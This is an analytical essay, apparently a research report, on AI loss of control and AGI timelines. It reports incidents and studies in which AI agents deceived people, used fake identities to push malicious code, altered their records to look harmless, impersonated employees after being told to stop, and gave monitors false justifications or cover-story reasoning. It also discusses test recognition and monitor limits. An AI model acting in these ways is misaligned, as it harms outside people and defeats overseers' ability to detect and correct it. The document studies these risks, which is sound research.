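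The claim about options and resources is known as instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. One mathematical defence of the claim, which Summerfield and colleagues mention, averages over all possible reward functions. But companies don't choose reward functions at random. They train models for particular jobs, and an agent correcting a spelling mistake gains nothing from more computing power. The best reply concerns difficult jobs where the permitted methods fail and the agent needs extra access to succeed. Training that rewards success on such jobs can also reward looking for ways around obstacles. This supports only the narrower claim that systems will seek as much access as the current task seems to need.

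Today's models understand human wishes very well, and developers fix the faults they find. Both are reasons to think the danger of wrong goals may be exaggerated, but a model can know what people want without acting on it. Developers reward the behaviour they observe, so a model could learn to win approval instead of doing what they intended, and they would see no difference until it acted where they weren't looking. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". With so many systems in use, it would be surprising if none had a wrong goal, but that doesn't establish how wrong the worst of those goals would be.

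The strongest objection to the last step comes partly from Russell's own work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine can have a reason to welcome correction. The machine is considering an action worth U to a person, but only the person knows U. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when U is positive, then:

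value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off. The result depends on two conditions, though, which a small example makes clear. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the person sometimes makes the wrong decision:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
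|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |

The machine has a reason to wait only while the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong. A machine that becomes very confident, rightly or wrongly, loses its reason to accept correction from fallible people. Nobody has shown that companies today train models to be uncertain in this way.

There is also the practical objection that people own the computers, can use one AI system to watch another, and don't have to give a coding agent access to a power station. The reply is that competition pushes companies to grant that access, as Kulveit and colleagues expect in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The last premise therefore depends as much on the access people grant as on how clever the system is.

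### Russell's "loss-of-control transition"

Gardels wrote in July 2026 that AI had already entered a loss-of-control transition and attributed this view to Russell. Russell's quoted words are more cautious. He describes a system "sufficiently capable that, whatever its objectives are, it's going to achieve them", even against people's wishes, and speaks of what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens".

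Public evidence up to December 2026 does not meet that criterion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something no one had asked them to do, but OpenAI could still pause training afterwards. The agent in UK AISI's test that same month did not achieve its goal. A system that tries to get around people and fails has the propensity Russell fears, but not enough of the capability.

Russell reports that most of the people he talks to think a different point has passed, when the time left before the transition became shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If the transition is four years away and the solution ten, that point is in the past. But an international slowdown that delayed the transition to twelve years away would reverse this, so it isn't a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense. Both numbers are guesses, and the people Russell talks to are not a random sample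 of experts. He adds that people at the companies say they are "not really even working on" the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the alignment research they publish, although there may well be far too little of it.

### What Mythos 5 did

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks and obtain a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected.

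In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It used fake identities to press for approval, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent was still pursuing the goal its testers had set, not a hidden one of its own. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) nevertheless treats the incident as an alignment failure, because acting as intended includes respecting the limits people have set. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It worked out that people could keep it from getting the data, and chose its actions based on how they were likely to respond.

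The test design was partly responsible, because some instructions mistakenly put the intended solution off limits and the agent could not finish within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. UK AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in some runs where the agent could have used the intended solution.

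The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They could have done so at any time during those three days but, like Wiener's operator, didn't know they needed to.

### Replaying the incident

When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code to rerun the incident without touching the real internet. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Each model did 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of information.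 The researchers also asked the models directly, from the same starting points, whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four relevant facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

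Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where, when questioned, they answered that a real person would suffer. This gap between answers and actions depends somewhat on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every clearly invalid reason the investigators found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favours models whose conclusions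 let them finish the task. In terms of the off-switch example, the model became more confident than the evidence justified and so lost its reason to stop.

They also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's research offers some support for this. Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not the results of separate audits. So some training transfers to very different situations, but training on the cases most like the test may transfer least. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training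 "often generalizes poorly".

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the investigators also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
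| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If those reasons are genuine, a more capable version of GPT-5.5 might attack. Even for Opus 5.5, zero attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% if the runs were independent, which is a lot for a model that does millions of tasks.

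The results also cast doubt on the earlier tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have gone further.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

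Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when investigators asked. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

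By a rough calculation, some of the improvement is probably real unless Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. Suppose the sceptical explanation is right, and the model always behaves when it recognises a test but otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, about 60% of the time. It would have to recognise 99.5% of the scenarios to bring its overall rate down to the observed 0.3%. If it recognised 90%, it would still attack in about 6% of runs, 20 times the observed rate. The calculation would be misleading if models recognised tests without mentioning it, or if they recognised precisely the scenarios in which they would otherwise have attacked.

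Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. It was right, and it might have been more careful on the real internet, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. But since models also suspect simulation during real work, a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was at stake.

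### The case against scheming research

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, published their criticism a year before the incident. They compared studies of scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, but overlooked how much they were prompting the animals. The effort collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed.

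Some famous evidence about AI had similar problems. Many people repeated the story that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker online and then lied to him about being blind. Fewer mentioned that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers, and the models did so. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this result is consistent with models simply following instructions.

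They also object to menacing cover stories. If a model is told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, it may waver between the two, and a researcher can report that it resisted shutdown. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. In one blackmail experiment, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do it in ordinary use.

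The 2026 investigation addresses much of this. The original incident involved a real maintainer, and nobody had written a story to tempt the model into deceit. Järviniemi and colleagues then did much of what Terrace had done. They counted attacks over hundreds of runs, varied the information one step at a time and compared several models. Their results also rule out the mundane explanation that Mythos 5 was just continuing a plan it found in its notes. In the 100 scenarios, the opening notes described earlier failures to solve the challenge, and the model still attacked outsiders in most runs.

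Summerfield and colleagues had also disputed the evidence that models recognise tests. The study they criticised had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They compared this to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones but cannot tell where its own computer is. The objection was fair in 2025, but it does not cover the later evidence, in which newer models said, unprompted and in the middle of a task, that they might themselves be in an alignment test.

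Other parts of the criticism still stand. All the 2026 scenarios were hacking challenges, where the task is to attack systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other kinds of work. They used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. They also relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. "Motivated reasoning" is the kind of psychological language that Summerfield and colleagues warned against, although Järviniemi and colleagues define the pattern by the direction of the errors, which they could count.

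It is also unclear how common such behaviour is outside tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, and found nothing as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to attack anybody real. In another study, Anthropic describes a case from ordinary use in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

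### When tests stop being informative

The threshold specific to strategic systems is the point at which tests and monitoring no longer reveal what a system would do. People may still be able to switch the system off, but they can't tell whether they need to.

Passing a test is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would evade correction if it could, and a safe model always passes:

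| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 95% | about 19% |

In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from the test. A failure would still be informative, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation.

On this evidence, Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, because it misbehaved openly in simulations. The newer Claude models are closer to it, because their testers can't say how much of the good behaviour would continue outside a test. Whether a model has crossed the threshold also depends on the tools available, so a better test could reverse that finding. Retesting archived models, as EleutherAI proposes, might show in hindsight when an older test had stopped working.

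Google DeepMind has written a version of this threshold into company policy. The 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when it is stealthy enough, and understands its own situation well enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further precautions. At that level the company proposes automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when the company can't rule this out even with such monitoring. Both levels concern capability, so a model could reach the second without any inclination to deceive, although the company would have trouble showing that it had none.

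A model can already mislead a monitor that reads its written reasoning by giving a false justification, without hiding that reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents with Mythos 5, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning described its actions as acceptable.

Researchers therefore want to examine the network's internal activity as well as its output. Before Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating internal activity into text were the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

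The most worrying reports concern models that outsiders can't test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the strongest internal models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or produced "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Others thought the problem could be fixed. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

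The sources were anonymous and gave no rates or test designs, so their account has the weakness of anecdotal evidence that Summerfield and colleagues described. It also shows that researchers were still catching some of the deception, though they can't count the cover stories they believed. UK AISI discovered what Mythos 5 was doing from unusual network traffic, without any insight into the model's aims. Such a check can still work when propensity tests have failed, as long as the model can't avoid it.

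## Why the arrival of AGI is a different date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive work, so the date it arrives depends on how broad AI's abilities are, while the date of losing control depends on whether people can still direct, correct or stop AI. These dates can differ because a system can evidently be good at getting around people without being good at most of what people do. In the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to try to get malicious code past a stranger, while another AI agent was losing money running a café in Stockholm. AGI forecasts are easier to find than forecasts of losing control, so people may be tempted to use them for both dates.

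### Three questions about AGI

In 2026, three groups gave median dates for AGI between 2032 and 2050. The earliest came from the national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed. In a separate survey in February, 59 leaders of the AI safety field gave 2033. The latest date came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave. Each group answered a different question:

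| Respondents | What has to be true | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, April to July | Advanced AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders, February | One or more AI systems can fully automate over 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them | 2033 |
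| LEAP experts, April to May | Over half the panel agrees that AGI exists, meaning a commercially available system that (1) can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks, and (2) costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

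A system could easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. Software that did every desk job brilliantly but cost four times as much as a person would satisfy LEAP's two criteria. It would fail the safety leaders' test because it would be too expensive and couldn't cut hair or lay bricks. Robots and software that could cheaply replace 92% of workers, but not good lawyers, would pass the safety leaders' test and fail LEAP's. The practitioners' wording is the loosest, since it doesn't specify which humans the AI must match or how to check.

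LEAP's question also depends on what panellists call AGI. Forecasters predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who expects such a system in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. A footnote in the institute's own summary leaves out this agreement and describes the question as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. It also raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human performance. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the panel's launch, after readers objected that it had presented predictions of what panellists would say as predictions of what would happen.

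The 2050 figure is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% point in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. The safety leaders gave the year of an unconditional 50% chance, so the gap between them and LEAP's experts is closer to 25 years than to 17.

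### Wording or respondents?

To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the respondents, researchers would have to ask different groups the same question and also vary the question within a group. LEAP did some of the first. Its superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, answered the same AGI question as its experts and gave a median of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' median. There is little evidence on the effect of wording beyond a comment from one safety leader, who would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

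Neither difference comes close to explaining the whole gap. The choice of respondents probably explains a good deal of it, since people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose careers in AI safety. But the national security practitioners, most of whom made their careers in government, gave an even earlier date under the loosest wording, which suggests wording matters too. LEAP's criteria, which include every occupation and require a majority vote, would push anyone's answer later. Recent news can't explain much of the gap, because the practitioners and the LEAP panel answered at overlapping times.

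All three surveys may already be out of date. LEAP also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. The best measured result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Forecasters who were too cautious about software may also have been too cautious about AGI, although AGI depends on AI's weakest skills as well as on software, its strongest.

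### Losing control without AGI

A system needs only certain abilities to escape control, and it may acquire those long before the others that AGI would require. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls AI's uneven abilities "jagged intelligence". In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he says AI may already have dangerous capabilities, whatever happens with AGI.

The Stockholm café shows how uneven these abilities were in mid-2026, and that an agent well short of AGI can still ignore a correction. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how Andon Labs put an agent named Mona in charge of the café. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Mona also impersonated an employee to apply for an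 alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name.

AI research might not require much more breadth than these agents had. Wiblin says nobody knows whether an AI needs a star researcher's insight to automate the work, or whether enough fast copies could do it while being merely adequate at parts of the job. If the copies are enough, a company's research could move faster than its reviewers can check it while its models still can't manage a shop. Narrow systems in other fields are also harder to supervise when they are fast and numerous, and people can come to depend on a system that does only one thing, such as clearing payments.

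LEAP's experts seem to expect AI to become very important before AGI arrives. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that the panel would recognise it by 2039. Society could therefore become deeply dependent on AI while most of the panel still thought AGI had not arrived.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that humans can lose some control of AI without AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that days after OpenAI disclosed it, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". But the models of that summer couldn't do most jobs, so they would have failed all three surveys' tests. The break-in meets only the milder definitions of losing control, so it doesn't show whether a severe loss would require AGI.

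In a hypothetical case of severe loss, a company in 2028 runs 50,000 copies of a model that is superb at machine learning and hacking but poor at everything else. The staff no longer read the changes it makes, and one of its successors copies itself to outside computers. To stay there, it has to obtain computing power, keep ahead of security teams and recover whenever a data centre cuts it off. That work is much messier than fixing a bug, so a narrow system might well fail at it within weeks. The scenario is more convincing if the narrow models build a general successor first. People would then lose control of the research before AGI existed, so a forecaster who dated the loss by AGI's arrival would date it too late. The loss would become hard to reverse at about the time AGI arrived.

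### AGI under control

An AGI could remain under control if it had little access to the outside world or no aims that outlasted its current task. It could also remain under control if its owners could reliably shut it down or decided never to use it for certain kinds of work.

Mathematics offers a partial example. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among many other results. Human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. Suppose the system behind such a proof were an AGI that could communicate only by submitting proofs. A simple program would check each proof and reject invalid ones, however persuasive the AGI was. The AGI could be cleverer than any mathematician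 and still have very little power.

This arrangement is hard to extend to other work because no program can verify a business strategy or a diplomatic letter in the same way, and the owners would make far more money by letting the AGI act. An AGI locked in a laboratory would count under the safety leaders' definition, which requires only that such a system be feasible, but not under LEAP's, which requires it to be on sale. Anyone who expects people to control AGI as LEAP defines it must therefore expect them to keep control while thousands of customers use it.

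Reliable shutdown would still help after an AGI was on sale. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face break-in, to deal with models that escape their guardrails. But in July, UK AISI took three days to notice that it should stop its agents, though it could have done so at any time. Anonymous employees also told Axios that their companies' strongest models were hard to contain, which suggests that controlling AGI would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible.

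### Why forecasters still watch for AGI

Each skill an AI system lacks gives people a way to stop it. A system that can hack but can't earn money may run out of computing power, and one that can't persuade anyone has to do without human help. An AGI would have few such gaps. It could probably also do AI research, and employers would have reason to give it most of their work, so several ways of losing control would become possible at about the same time.

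Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2036. They put the chance that humans lose control by then at 30% if AGI arrives and 5% if it doesn't. The total chance of losing control by 2036 is then 20% (0.18 + 0.02), and nine-tenths of that comes from the cases where AGI arrives. Evidence that AGI will come later should therefore lower the forecaster's estimate considerably. But humans are still in control in 2036 in 70% of the cases where AGI arrives by then, so the date of AGI would be a poor estimate of the date humans lose control.

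How closely the two dates are linked depends on how hard capable systems are to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to two prominent sceptics, rejects their view that AI is a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs. If breakthroughs are necessary and nobody makes them in time, the 30% figure is too low and the two dates are closer together.

### Capability and power

The sceptics Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it affected the war at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, partly because every kind of definition fails. Some definitions describe effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which nobody can test in a laboratory.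 Others require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe. Most rely on benchmarks, but companies can train systems to do well on a benchmark without making them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is about control, distinguishes capability, what a system can do when someone gives it a task, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. They find both in Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which includes the capability to prove unsolved theorems as well as powers that people have to grant, such as acting on the internet and ordering materials. Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a chain in which rising capability leads to more power, which leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence expect the first step to happen and try to align the system before the second. Narayanan and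 Kapoor would prevent the first step by giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically when it crosses a limit. They conclude that there is no critical point in AI development at which human control becomes infeasible.

They expect businesses to want such limits because a badly controlled product loses money, and they give driverless car companies as an example. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

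The argument shows that the arrival of AGI need not be the date when humans lose control. If a system's power depends on its access, two equally capable systems can be under very different degrees of control. But there could still be a critical point at which people have granted AI too much power to take it back.

The incidents of July 2026 also weaken the distinction. A system that is good enough at hacking can gain access nobody granted it, and so take the first step in the chain by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, yet the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. They had also expected a system that behaved badly to fail its early tests, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 after rating its alignment as roughly comparable to an earlier model's. Other events that month fit their view better.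 A human reviewer rejected Mythos 5's malicious code, and ordinary network monitoring exposed the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend outside defences of this kind. Their essay excludes military AI, where competition might lead governments to grant access that a cautious business would refuse.

Narayanan developed the argument in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He treats AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as four dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. A company might automate the search for small improvements, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search", without replacing the creativity of human researchers. The pair's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 whose two case studies suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

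He still takes self-improvement seriously. In the lecture, he defends his framework on the condition "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". The earlier essay on milestones called for early warning systems for self-improvement because definitions of AGI don't capture it. People who fear a loss of control could accept that advice without agreeing with him on anything else.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

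Some people say that AGI is already here. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said so on a podcast in March 2026, as pontifexaaman recounts in *The Bridge to AGI*. The interviewer had defined AGI as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang agreed that AI could do this, then added that people use such a product for a couple of months "and it kind of dies away". That definition does not require AGI to keep the company going.

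In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. Its evidence includes a benchmark in which agents must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. How general a model seems can therefore depend on the software around it.

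AGI used to have a legal meaning for OpenAI, because its arrival would trigger terms in a contract with Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that this is no longer the case and that AGI is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler calls AGI a marketing term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser likewise writes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped.

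Several of the national security practitioners had rejected the concept of AGI by mid-July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. One told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment. They were a minority, but officials can decide how much access to give a military system without settling whether it is AGI. Narayanan accepts that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, but he does not think people have lost control of them.

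If Brockman is right, AGI arrived in September while people could still stop it, and it could not have caused the Hugging Face break-in about seven weeks earlier. By LEAP's wording, AGI has probably not arrived, since most panellists expected decades to pass before they would agree that it had. The public evidence up to December 2026 therefore belongs in the left-hand column of the table below, in a row that depends on the definition of AGI. The two cells in the bottom row could look alike for some time if the systems were hiding their aims.

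| | People can still direct, correct and stop AI | People no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| **No AGI** | AI is superb at some jobs and fails at others, such as running a café. Agents sometimes break their limits, but staff who notice can stop them and repair the damage | Narrow systems run research or essential services that nobody can check or replace. Attempts to stop them fail or would be ruinous, yet the same systems still can't do many ordinary jobs |
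| **AGI** | AI outperforms good professionals at nearly all desk work. People refuse it access or withdraw it, the refusal holds, and unannounced shutdown tests succeed | AI can do nearly any desk job, and attempts to correct or remove it fail or cost too much. The economy may look healthy for years |

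## How dates are drawn from trends in AI research automation

Forecasters who expect the danger to come from AI improving AI try to predict when AI research will be automated, rather than when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project publishes a detailed model for this purpose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) rebuilt the model in August 2026 around a new measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that progress was already much faster than the August version had predicted.

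The model estimates when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder fully automates coding, but people may still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher also makes those choices, and a company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is much better than those experts.

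### Three ways to anchor the model

The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with how efficiently the software uses it. If better software lets a company train an equally good AI on half the chips, effective compute has doubled without new hardware. The model projects growth in effective compute from chips, human researchers and the help AI gives to research. The forecasters must then estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Nobody has built one, so they extend a trend in something measurable, which they call an anchor.

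Forecasters originally based their dates on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change moves the forecast milestone about six months earlier. Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons will double faster over time, which can change the date greatly.

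The second anchor is revenue. The forecasters compare the leading AI developer's annual revenue with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They extend that trend and guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Revenue at least shows that customers find the systems useful, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for its own research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Some of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, came to make up more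 of the total.

The August update gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon or its owner's revenue. The part of the uplift that AI adds also seems to follow a steadier exponential than the time horizon does. However, uplift is harder to measure than time horizons.

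Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he guessed the inputs for all three. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift figures.

### The uplift calculation

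An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles at a steady rate, then:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. That takes log₂(19/1), or 4.25 doublings, which is about 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. Other defensible inputs give quite different dates:

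| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.66 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.25 | 42 | Early 2030 |
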